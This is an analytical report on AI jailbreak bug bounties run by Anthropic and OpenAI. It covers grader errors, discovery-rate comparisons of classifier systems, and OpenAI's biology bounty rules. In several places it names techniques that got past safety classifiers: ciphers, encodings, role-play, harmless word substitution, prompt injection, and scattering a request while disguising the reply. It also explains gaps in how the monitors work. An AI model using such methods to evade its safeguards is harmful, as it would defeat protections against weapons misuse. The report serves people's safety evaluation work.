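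Anthropic and HackerOne described even the smaller prize differently. Anthropic offered it to the first person to pass all eight levels, while HackerOne said it would go to the first to pass them "with different jailbreaks". If the first person to pass had used a universal jailbreak, they could have claimed both prizes under Anthropic's wording but only the larger one under HackerOne's. The question never came up because separate entrants won the two prizes.

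### What the grader got wrong

Claude graded the demo without a rubric, judging whether an entrant's answer shared enough detail with an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic published no figure for how much shared detail was enough.

After the challenge, Anthropic went through the grader's records and reported what it found:

- The grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% of those for question 4.
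- About 1% of the refused submissions for question 4 would have passed if Anthropic had rerun the grader with extra steps to decode the answer and with a model not trained to refuse.
- In total, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a rerun.

The refusals are understandable, since Claude's developers train it to avoid dangerous chemistry and grading involved reading answers about chemical weapons. The most successful attacks also made grading harder. Anthropic lists them as ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing telltale words with harmless ones, and prompt injection, which slips instructions to a model inside other text. An encoding that hides an answer from the output classifier also hides it from the grader, unless something decodes it first.

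Applying the figures to a hypothetical total of 100,000 submissions, 5,000 of them for question 4, helps show whether the figures are consistent.

| Quantity | How many |
|---|---|
| Submissions the grader refused, all questions (1%) | 1,000 |
| Submissions the grader refused, question 4 (10% of 5,000) | 500 |
| Question 4 refusals that should have been passes (1% of 500) | 5 |
| Submissions with a different outcome on a rerun (0.26%) | 260 |

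Question 4 can't have produced most of the errors. Even if every refusal in the challenge had been on question 4, 1% of them would account for only ten of the 260 errors. Perhaps Anthropic meant that 1% of all question 4 submissions should have passed, and wrote "refusals" by mistake. That would raise the count from five to 50, still far too few.

At least 250 of the 260 must therefore have come from a source the post doesn't discuss. They may have been refusals on the other seven questions, but then more than a quarter of those refusals must have involved an answer that deserved to pass, compared with one in a hundred on question 4. More plausibly, many were answers that the grader did score but would have scored differently the second time, since language models can give different verdicts on the same text. The three figures are therefore compatible, but they don't explain the main source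 of error or show how many of the changed outcomes would have helped entrants and how many would have hurt them.

Pliny said on the podcast that the judge had been "very buggy", with many false positives and false negatives. He gave no numbers, and he based his view on a short run through a faulty interface. The 0.26% figure doesn't refute him, though, because rerunning a grader mostly tests whether its verdicts are consistent. An answer that the grader wrongly accepts every time would not show up in that figure.

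### How a small error rate can pick the winner

An error rate of 0.26% mattered little for most submissions, because an entrant who got a wrong verdict on the second level could try again a minute later. But the outcome of the challenge depended on very few submissions. Four entrants passed question 8, the last one, and Anthropic mentions two more who had passed question 7 but not question 8. On those figures, six of the 13,960 entrants reached the last level. One wrong verdict there could add or remove a winner, change the date of the first full pass, or decide who got $10,000 for being first.

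Anthropic evidently saw this, because it corrected the grading errors and regraded those two entrants' submissions itself. It didn't state the result explicitly, but the number of full passes stayed at four, so presumably neither entrant had earned one.

It made sense to look there first, but the check did not cover people who had dropped out earlier. Everyone who reached the last question had already passed question 4, where the grader refused one submission in ten. Anthropic says that in most cases users ran the grader again, which works if refusals are random. If something in the answer triggered the refusal, resubmitting it would often fail again, and an entrant might reasonably conclude that the jailbreak didn't work and either start over or leave. Anthropic doesn't report how many people gave up at that question.

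Errors in the entrant's favour can matter even when they are rare, because one wrong pass is enough and entrants could submit as often as they liked. If a grader wrongly accepted an inadequate answer once in 400 tries, at random, an entrant who submitted 100 inadequate answers would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one through, and an entrant who submitted 300 would have about a 53% chance. Those numbers are invented, and real errors are probably not so random. But the counted participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, so some of them may well have made hundreds of submissions.

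### Five days for a crowd

The most quotable result was that the system resisted for five of the planned seven days. This is calendar time, so it depends on the number of attackers as well as on how hard the system was to break.

Spread evenly over the week, 3,700 hours comes to more than 500 hours of work a day, which would take one person working 40 hours a week about three months. No single entrant can have worked more than the 120 hours in five days. The "five days" therefore represents thousands of hours of collective work, though any one attacker may have worked quite few.

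Whether a bigger crowd would have broken the system sooner depends on how attackers succeed. If every hour of anyone's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a lone attacker working eight hours a day should expect to need about 125 days, while 100 such attackers should expect to need little more than one. If instead every attacker needs 40 hours to learn how the system behaves and work up through the levels, the first success comes on the fifth day of full-time work, whether ten people take part or ten thousand. Calendar time is therefore a good measure of difficulty in the second case but a very poor one in the first.

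The timing of the finishes in February doesn't look purely random. No one finished in the first five days, and four entrants finished in the last two. If each of the four had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would be less than 1%. Several things could explain the bunching. Entrants had to clear eight levels in order, which takes time. Prizes weren't offered until the third day. The sixth and seventh days were a weekend, when people with jobs had more time. Entrants could also have picked up ideas from one another, as at least one of them, Pliny, was describing his attempts in public. The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations, and with only four passes, the pattern may be partly due to chance.

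The five days therefore include two without prize money and three for which entrants could hope to be paid. If the challenge had offered $20,000 from the start, it might have ended sooner against the same classifiers.

It would be more informative to know how many hours Tagliabue, or Ismailov and Asanova together, worked before they succeeded. Anthropic had estimated individual participants' hours from its logs in the 2024 bounty and could presumably have done so here, but it published only the total. Dividing that total by four, or by one, gives hours per success across all participants. Hundreds of them never came close, so the result isn't an estimate of how long a capable attacker needs.

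### Why the demo was easier than a real attack

Anthropic gave two reasons why the demo was easier to attack than a deployed product would be. The grader gave attackers instant feedback, an advantage that Sharma and colleagues had already noted in the 2024 bounty. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that entrants could look for weaknesses in a fixed target. On a live service, it could find and investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

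The feedback helped entrants more in the demo than in the 2024 bounty, because demo entrants could resubmit as often as they liked. It would help a trained chemist less, since a chemist can often tell whether an answer is sound by reading it.

How much the second reason matters depends on what a company does in practice, which the demo couldn't test. The demo recorded nearly 900 chats for each counted participant, many of them presumably blocked, which supports the idea that people working at a jailbreak ought to stand out from ordinary customers. But the company has to notice them before they succeed, and an attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts. An attacker using a method that someone else has already perfected may need only a handful of messages and might never attract attention.

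Anthropic's list leaves out some conditions of the demo that worked against the attackers. They had a week, while a determined person might take months. They also had to get all eight answers to win a prize, and to do so with a single method to win the larger sum, whereas a real attacker faces no such rules.

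## Anthropic's 2025 bounties: comparing classifiers by discovery rate

Three months after the public challenge, Anthropic opened another bounty, this time for attacks on an updated, unreleased version of its classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks that could elicit information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers from the 2024 programme had already started, and newcomers could apply for an invitation. The programme ran until 18 May 2025. Anthropic kept it invite-only so that staff could give timely feedback, which would have been difficult with the 13,960 people who tried the public demo.

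Anthropic was then preparing to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, the part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that requires stronger safeguards for models that might help someone make such weapons. On 22 May, the company moved the entrants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with those safeguards. In a safeguards report that month, Anthropic listed a bug bounty with substantial rewards among its measures for meeting the standard.

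Anthropic did not say what entrants had found by the time the May bounty closed. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using figures that probably include results from that bounty. They don't say which bounty each set of figures comes from, but the oldest system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the maximum reward started at $25,000, as in the May bounty.

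### Four classifier systems

The last-generation system in the comparison has the same design as the one in the 2024 bounty, so its output classifier reads the answer without the prompt. Suppose the classifier is meant to block sourdough recipes, and someone asks for one with "sand" written for flour and "confetti" for the starter. The answer explains how to mix wet sand with confetti and contains nothing for the classifier to flag.

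An exchange classifier closes this gap by checking the answer together with the prompt. It uses about 50% more compute than the last-generation system because a larger model processes every answer.

To cut that cost, the researchers built a two-stage system. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that makes the decision. Flagging a harmless request by mistake only leads to a second check, so Anthropic could set the small classifier to flag exchanges very readily.

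The production system first checks traffic with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model calculates as it writes. The model calculates these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. The whole system uses about 3.5% as much computing as the last-generation classifiers.

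| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

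All four systems refused fewer than one in a thousand real requests, so the comparison avoids the main problem with the 2024 prototype, its 44% refusal rate. The last-generation system refused the largest share of ordinary traffic and still had the most vulnerabilities per query, so a lenient threshold can't explain its poor result. The production system refused about 40% more than the two-stage system, so some of its advantage could come from being stricter, although the researchers measured the two at different times.

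Anthropic wrote in a summary for general readers that the production system's refusal rate was 87% lower than that of the original classifiers, which was 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The rate is about a third lower than that of the last-generation system in the table.

### Counting vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Anthropic had judged its earlier bounties mainly by whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. That test does little to rank four systems. Entrants found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system and one for the exchange classifier, so both would fail. The two-stage and production systems would both pass, even though entrants sent nearly three times as many queries to the two-stage system as to the production system.

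Cunningham and colleagues lowered the threshold from all eight questions to at least six, their definition of a high-risk vulnerability. This gave them 21 vulnerabilities across the four campaigns, compared with about five if they had counted only universal jailbreaks. They then divided each count by the number of queries. The last-generation system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000, and the production system had one per 198,000. They made this discovery rate their main measure because they expected raw counts and discovery times to depend much more on how heavily people had attacked each system.

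The discovery rate covers only the search for a jailbreak, so it does not measure the chance that a forbidden question will get through. An entrant may send thousands of failed queries before finding a method that works nearly every time.

The query totals cover only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Ordinary customers see refusals on less than 0.1% of requests, so few would reach 5% by accident. The rule therefore separates attackers from other users much better than the 2024 test for active participants did.

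The rule counts either all of a user's queries or none of them. If a user sends 1,000 queries and the classifiers refuse 60, all 1,000 count, including any on unrelated topics, but if the classifiers refuse only 40, none count.

This can distort the rate in either direction. An attacker who has learned to stay below the classifiers' threshold gets few refusals, so their queries may be left out of the total, while any vulnerability they report presumably still counts. The system would then look weaker than it is. An attacker who leaves a script running overnight adds thousands of low-effort queries, which makes the system look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues describe no check for scripted traffic like the one Sharma and colleagues ran in 2024.

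### How much could be luck?

The production system's discovery rate is about 3.7 times lower than the last-generation system's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If entrants had found one more, the rate would have doubled.

An exact test on the published counts shows how easily luck could produce the gap. Assume that the two systems are equally hard to break, so that every query has the same small chance of leading to a vulnerability. Entrants sent the two systems 695,000 + 198,000 = 893,000 queries and found 14 vulnerabilities. The production system received 198,000 of those queries, or 22.2%, so each vulnerability had a 22.2% chance of turning up there, and about three of the 14 should have done so. Only one did. The chance of seeing one or fewer is the sum of two terms:

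- None of the 14 on the production system: 0.778¹⁴ ≈ 0.030
- Exactly one of the 14: 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.119

The total is about 0.15, so if the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the production system would occur in about one of every seven comparisons. Researchers commonly want this probability to be below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the combined queries to it and the last-generation system. Entrants found two vulnerabilities in it, so the sum has three terms, for zero, one and two of the 15 vulnerabilities. These are 0.015, 0.071 and 0.163, which add up to about 0.25. The same method works for other pairs of classifiers.

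| Comparison | Vulnerabilities in the newer system | Its share of the queries | One-sided probability if equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier with last-generation | 2 of 15 | 24.5% | 0.25 |
| Two-stage with last-generation | 5 of 18 | 45.0% | 0.11 |
| Production with last-generation | 1 of 14 | 22.2% | 0.15 |
| Production with two-stage | 1 of 6 | 25.8% | 0.51 |
| All three newer systems with last-generation | 8 of 21 | 58.8% | 0.045 |

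No single system is clearly better than another on these counts. The combined row is the table's best evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, since all three newer systems do that. But the grouping was chosen after the results were known, so 0.045 overstates the strength of that evidence.

A 95% confidence interval puts the production system's true discovery rate between less than 1% and about 180% of the last-generation system's, so the production system might be more than a hundred times harder to break or somewhat easier. More queries would have narrowed this interval. If entrants had sent the production system 396,000 queries and found two vulnerabilities, the observed rate would have been the same, but the probability would have fallen from 0.15 to about 0.05.

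These calculations also treat the vulnerabilities as independent, which they probably aren't. Someone with a method that answers six questions can adjust it and soon have another that answers seven. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people found the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, or how different two attacks had to be to count separately. If, for illustration, five people found all 13, the comparison with the production system would be five against one when counting people instead of vulnerabilities, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about 60% of the time. Any clustering of this kind weakens the comparison.

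### What changed between the campaigns

Apart from luck, the tests themselves differed. Anthropic revised the programme before it tested the two-stage and production systems, and some of the revisions probably raised the discovery rate while others lowered it.

| Change for the two-stage and production campaigns | Likely effect on the discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Four of the eight target questions replaced | Unknown, since the new ones may be easier or harder |
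| Top reward of $35,000 | Up |
| Lower rewards for attacks that answer fewer questions | Down, since a six-question attack is worth less |
| Payment multiplied by 1.05 for each answer with 75% of the unguarded model's detail | Unclear, since entrants may spend longer improving attacks they already have |
| Old questions and their rubrics given to entrants | Up |
| Free access to a special version of the model, in place of credits | Down, if entrants send more queries per attempt |
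| Entrants required to document their work and estimate their time | Slightly down, if some don't bother to report |

The change in rewards for partial attacks matters most for this measure. An attack needs to answer only six questions to count as a high-risk vulnerability, but someone who had reached six now had a reason to keep working and might never submit the attack. However, the researchers found that the sample questions and rubrics improved the quality of submissions, and entrants who have seen a rubric waste less time on answers that won't pass.

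The old credits could also have distorted the early figures, because entrants could spend them on other things. Anthropic replaced them partly to prevent misuse of its platform. The 5% rule should remove most of the unrelated traffic, but not harmless queries from people who were also attacking the system.

The guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this made little difference to the comparison between the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, because the 2025 paper had shown that a system's strength depends mostly on its classifiers. That is reasonable for requests the classifiers catch, but an attack that gets past them still has to produce a good answer, and a more capable model may be better at following a complicated disguised request. Claude Opus 4 may therefore have been easier to attack in this respect,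 in which case the exchange classifier did better than its discovery rate suggests. The size of this effect is unknown.

The programme's rules stayed broadly the same between the last-generation and exchange campaigns, and between the two-stage and production campaigns. These two comparisons are the fairest in the paper, and their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.51.

The researchers also ran a test that avoids most of these problems. They ran several classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 exchanges, so changes in rewards or questions could not affect the result. The exchanges came from red-teamers whose attempts Anthropic had never used to train classifiers. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe alone, which nearly matched a classifier that needs much more compute.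 The two together did better than either alone.

However, nobody could adapt an attack to the new classifiers in this test. The researchers also chose the combined system's weights on the same data they used to score it, although they found equal weights worked almost as well.

As in the 2024 bounty, faults in the surrounding infrastructure acted as jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether any of the 21 vulnerabilities came from such a fault.

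### Discovery times and the 1,736 hours

Cunningham and colleagues estimated 1,736 red-teamer hours for the production system, using the 2024 log method with five-minute intervals. They give no reason for choosing five minutes, and intervals this short may understate the effort.

Entrants sent 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, about 114 an hour, or nine or ten in each active five-minute interval. Few people write prompts that fast, so some of the queries probably came from scripts, and some may have come from entrants who tried one jailbreak on all eight target questions in quick succession. This is another reason not to treat a query as a fixed unit of effort. The paper doesn't give total hours for the other three systems, so readers can't calculate vulnerabilities per hour to check whether the ranking holds.

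Entrants reported how long they had spent developing each successful attack. The four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system took 27 hours on average, while the one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. All five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and the single vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours.

These numbers are hard to compare, because the 27 and 100 hours are for universal jailbreaks, while the 33 and 30 hours are for attacks that needed to answer only six questions. The 100 hours can also make the exchange classifier seem harder to break than it was. Entrants found one other vulnerability in it, which must have taken less than 30 hours, because the researchers describe the production system's 30 hours as the longest minimum time for any of the four.

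The production system had the longest minimum development time, but this isn't very strong evidence either. The minimum tends to be shorter when a system has more vulnerabilities, and the production system had one while the last-generation system had 13. Even if all 14 attacks had development times drawn from the same distribution, the production system's time would exceed the shortest of the other 13 in 13 cases out of 14.

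These times also come only from people who succeeded. An entrant who spent 200 hours and found nothing adds to the query count but not to the average time, so breaking a system looks quicker than it was for most entrants.

### Universal jailbreaks from outside the bounty

Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak in the two-stage campaign got the system to answer all the target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. They add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

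Bounty entrants had sent the two-stage system 569,000 queries, more than twice as many as the exchange classifier received, for rewards of up to $35,000, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The experts' success, reported in a footnote, shows that such jailbreaks existed and that people with enough skill and the right tools could find them. The bounty's failure to produce one was therefore partly due to who took part and how they worked.

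The researchers don't name the experts or say how many universal jailbreaks the experts found or how long it took. In their acknowledgements, they thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but they don't link any of them to the footnote.

The discovery rate excludes the experts' jailbreaks from the five vulnerabilities and their queries from the 569,000. By this measure, the two-stage system nearly matches the exchange classifier, with 0.00878 vulnerabilities per thousand queries against 0.00885. Including the experts' results might change their ranking.

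It is also unclear how well the production system would withstand expert attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for it, and Anthropic repeats in its summary that no red-teamer has discovered one, without mentioning that experts had broken the two-stage system. The paper gives no separate result for an expert attack on the production system. Entrants also sent it only about a third as many queries as the two-stage system, so its clean record in the bounty is weaker evidence than the same record was for the two-stage system, which turned out to have universal jailbreaks. The probe may make the production system harder for experts to break, but the bounty can't show whether it does.

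The researchers' wording also varies. They say that no jailbreak of the production system answered all eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail. For the two-stage system, the standard is detail "similar to" the unguarded model's. An attack that answered every question with 60% of that detail would meet the first standard but might not meet the second.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

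Cunningham and colleagues used two attacks to get requests past the classifiers. In both, they scattered the request in pieces through a longer text and had Claude Opus 4 disguise its reply. These disguises also lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Without a disguise, the model scored about 49 points above guessing. The milder attack reduced that margin to 24 points, roughly half, and the more damaging attack reduced it to seven points, about 15% of the original. An attacker using the more damaging method would get answers to difficult questions only slightly better than chance.

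The results are harder to apply to the bounty. The researchers don't say whether either attack came from a bounty entrant. Neither attack used the trick that exchange classifiers are designed to catch, in which the answer makes sense only alongside the prompt, so it is unknown how much that trick degrades the model's answers. Performance could also fall less on the target questions than on GPQA, because reasoning through a hard problem in disguised text may be more difficult than writing down a recipe the model already knows well.

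The rubrics don't measure this loss directly, because Cunningham and colleagues kept the 2024 grading method, which doesn't deduct points for mistakes. A sourdough answer with the wrong water ratio, rising time and oven temperature might still pass a grader that checked only for those kinds of detail. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities, so readers can't tell whether the single attack on the production system left the model nearly intact or badly degraded.

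The difference between the two attacks worries the researchers more than the accuracy losses reassure them. If one disguise reduces accuracy far less than another, attackers can probably find one that reduces it even less.

Anthropic relies on this loss in a February 2026 risk report. The company expects that making a biological weapon would take a non-expert months and dozens of queries, so a jailbreak that fails quickly or gives poor answers is of limited use. Most of the jailbreaks it knew of seemed to weaken the model, sometimes substantially, though it says its testing was limited.

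### The standing programme and later bounties

Anthropic also runs a continuous bounty on the classifiers that protect its released models. According to the risk report, the bounty has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025. They work on eight biological questions, and an automated process judges whether the answers are informative enough. Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty before deploying significant changes to its classifiers.

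The risk report lists a maximum reward of $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, while the programme's rules, dated 16 March 2026, list a maximum of $35,000. The difference might reflect a bonus, a change or an error. Both documents describe smaller payments for less complete attacks.

The risk report's account of the bounty gives no count of queries or vulnerabilities, so nobody can calculate a discovery rate for the standing programme. According to the report, bounty participants and outside testers had both found jailbreaks by February 2026, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though this took longer than it had hoped. The company knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025.

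The discovery rate doesn't measure how long a jailbreak takes to fix, which matters as much to an attacker as how hard it is to find. Two classifiers could have the same discovery rate while one stayed open to a known attack for a day and the other for two months. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

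Anthropic also monitors what universal jailbreaks sell for on black markets. If buyers paid more than the bounty, skilled attackers would have a reason not to report their methods. The discovery rate would then fall even if the classifiers had not improved.

In July 2026, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It published a draft severity scale with five levels. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on (its universality, which decided the outcome of the 2024 bounty), how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

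The biology bounties compare an answer with the unguarded model's, while the new cyber scale compares it with what attackers can already get elsewhere. An answer that would easily pass a rubric scores zero for taking the attacker further if the same information is easy to find, and a zero there ends the scoring.

The cyber scale accounts for effort in its availability score. A technique that is already public gets the maximum, while one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero. Anthropic cannot lower the final level, but it can raise it if it thinks the scores understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak exposes a serious flaw in widely used software.

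## OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI announced its first biology bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, this label means that a model might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm and that OpenAI has to put safeguards in place. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give such help and applied the label as a precaution.

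OpenAI ran three rounds, each on a single model, and in July 2026 turned the last into a standing private programme. In each round it invited people from a vetted list of biology red-teamers and considered applications from others. Applicants in 2025 gave their track record and a 150-word plan, while applicants to the standing programme give only their name, affiliation and experience.

Each of OpenAI's three rounds began after the model had launched, so a jailbreak could lead to a fix but not delay the launch. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025, by contrast, tested classifiers before their release.

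### The rules of each round

The table lists the published terms. They come from OpenAI, except for the start date for testing GPT-5.5, which comes from VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. A "clean chat" is a new conversation with no earlier messages, and Codex Desktop is OpenAI's desktop coding application.

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Standing programme |
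|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 17 to 29 July 2025 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Rolling, announced 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Ongoing, on GPT-5.6 |
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology | A "predefined biosafety challenge" |
| Method | One prompt from a clean chat | One prompt from a clean chat, "without prompting moderation" | One prompt from a clean chat, "without prompting moderation" | A universal jailbreak |
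| Main prize | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | None | None listed |
| Partial wins | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |

When OpenAI raised the main prize in July 2026, entrants still working on GPT-5.5 qualified for the higher amount until their round ended on 27 July.

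OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and changed their description from "bio/chem" to "bio", so it may have just dropped the chemistry. The cut looks like a large concession, but outsiders can't tell whether the five questions are easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

To illustrate how much the cut could matter, suppose an entrant's prompt gets any given question answered 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would clear ten questions in a row about 11% of the time and five about 33% of the time. But if the entrant may run the prompt three times on each question and submit the best answer, the chance of clearing all ten rises to about 92%, and the number of questions hardly matters. OpenAI's public rules don't specify how many attempts an entrant may make.

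OpenAI gave no reason for dropping the $10,000 multi-prompt prize from the GPT-5.5 round. Five prompts that each unlock one of the five questions give a person the same dangerous information as one prompt that unlocks all five. Since April 2026, someone with five such prompts has been eligible only for a discretionary award.

In the first three rounds, OpenAI also reserved the main prize for the first "true universal jailbreak". Because entrants' findings are confidential, someone who joined late might not know whether the prize was still available. The July 2026 announcement offers the $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak", without the word "first", which may mean that OpenAI will now pay more than one finder.

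### One prompt or one strategy

On a strict reading, OpenAI's rule requires a fixed prompt, which is harder to write than one that can be adapted to each question. Suppose the five questions were how to bake sourdough, make croissants, brew beer, culture yoghurt and pickle cabbage. An entrant presents each question as part of an exam for apprentice bakers. The model answers the first two but refuses the one about beer, which doesn't fit the story. If adaptation were allowed, the entrant could change "bakers" to "brewers", but a fixed prompt needs a story that suits all five questions.

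A fixed prompt also makes the classifiers harder to evade. Entrants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty did well by rewording each question in vague terms, but the same rewording won't work for every question. If entrants must insert OpenAI's questions unchanged, a classifier that reads the prompt receives the full forbidden question. The rules leave open whether entrants may apply the same transformation, such as an encoding, to every question. If this is allowed, the test is considerably easier.

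A fixed prompt that works on every question is probably the most dangerous kind of jailbreak to have in circulation, because anyone can copy and paste it. It is also the easiest kind to judge, because graders don't have to decide how much rewording is too much, as Anthropic had to for its borderline winner in February 2025.

However, the one-prompt test leaves out the behaviour that OpenAI worries about most. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company writes that it expects people to seek severe harm mainly through "persistent probing" over weeks or months. These people will reword questions, hold long conversations and piece together partial answers, so an unclaimed single-prompt bounty is only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop them.

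A test that accepts an adaptable strategy covers more of this behaviour, but it can count a method that a non-expert couldn't use because it depends on skill at rewording. It also fails an attacker who needs one strategy for three of the questions and another for the remaining two, even though that attacker gets every answer. The discontinued $10,000 prize covered this case.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI requires a single prompt or only a single strategy. The ChatGPT agent card describes the bounty as a "ladder" of steps that researchers try to solve "with a single jailbreak strategy". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* also refers to a single strategy, but OpenAI published it on 23 April 2026, the day it opened applications for a round whose rules asked for one prompt. The word "strategy" may just be loose drafting, or OpenAI's judges may accept more rewording than the rules suggest. An entrant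 would want to know which before spending weeks on a fixed prompt.

The clean-chat requirement is also ambiguous. OpenAI might let entrants open a new chat for each question, or it might expect one chat to produce every answer. A single chat would be harder, because a refusal partway through would ruin the whole attempt. Under either reading, entrants can't use earlier messages to work on the model gradually.

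### Answering "without prompting moderation"

The GPT-5 rules don't define moderation, but OpenAI's system cards describe the checks that the new phrase probably covers.

Two safeguard classifiers monitor each conversation. The first, a fast model, decides only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a second, reasoning model determines which category of OpenAI's biological policy the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the monitored model's calls to outside tools and its final answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse and bans the accounts of people who seem to be trying to make a biological threat.

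The first classifier picks out every conversation about biology, including harmless ones, and passes it to the second model. If that counted as "prompting moderation", almost every entry would fail, so the phrase more likely refers to a block or a warning.

The addition matters when only part of an answer reaches the user. OpenAI acknowledges in the ChatGPT agent card that users could briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the agent's visible steps, before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks this information is unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm. Under the July 2025 rules, an entrant could have argued that briefly seeing it counted as an answer to the question. The GPT-5 rules seem to exclude that argument. Anthropic faced a comparable case in 2024, when a fault let entrants receive text after the classifier had flagged it.

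The stricter wording makes sense for modeling an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed, since each alarm risks a ban. But it also disqualifies a prompt that gets full answers to all the questions and sets off an alarm on just one. OpenAI would presumably want to hear about that prompt, though its finder can't know whether it will earn anything.

The bounty rules require entrants to have a ChatGPT account but don't specify whether OpenAI exempts them from bans. While testing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, which queued every red-teamer active on those days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. Without an exemption, bounty entrants would have few attempts, which is much closer to a real attacker's position than being able to fail thousands of times without being banned.

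OpenAI has published figures on how well the checks work, using difficult test cases labelled by biology experts. The cases included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the second model. The updated model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. Because the cases were chosen to be difficult, these figures can't be used to work out the false-positive rate on ordinary requests.

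### What OpenAI has not published

Several things that Anthropic disclosed about its 2024 bounty remain private at OpenAI:

- the questions, and even the areas of biology they cover
- how detailed an answer has to be for OpenAI to accept it
- who grades the answers, and whether an automated grader is involved
- whether entrants can resubmit or appeal
- how many people took part, and how many hours or queries they spent
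- whether anyone won a prize, or received a discretionary award

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the questions private, but publishing the other items would reveal little about how to attack the model. The missing threshold may matter most, because an answer can pass a rubric and still be of little use to a beginner, as Anthropic's 2024 bounty showed. OpenAI has scored answers against rubrics in some of its own red-teaming exercises and judged their practical usefulness in others.

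As of early October 2026, no results from any round appear to be public. OpenAI announced the standing programme in July 2026 without reporting how the earlier rounds had gone, and no entrant seems to have published an account of taking part. OpenAI might have doubled the prize because nobody had won and it wanted stronger entrants, or because entrants had found jailbreaks and it wanted more of them.

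The missing results matter more because OpenAI cites the bounty when arguing that its models are safe enough to release. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considers this risk small enough for three main reasons: such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and the company expects to discover and respond to jailbreaks through the bounty and a "rapid remediation" team. This team checks that a reported jailbreak works, confirms that the safeguards missed it, fixes the gap and considers whether the model needs retraining.

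In this argument, the bounty is a way of finding holes, whereas Anthropic has mainly used its bounties to measure how strong its classifiers are. This difference may partly explain why OpenAI has published no figures for hours or queries. But outsiders still need to know whether OpenAI's method works. The number of jailbreaks the bounty has supplied and the time each fix took would show this, and OpenAI has published neither.

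### The case for and against the non-disclosure agreement

In the first three rounds, OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications.

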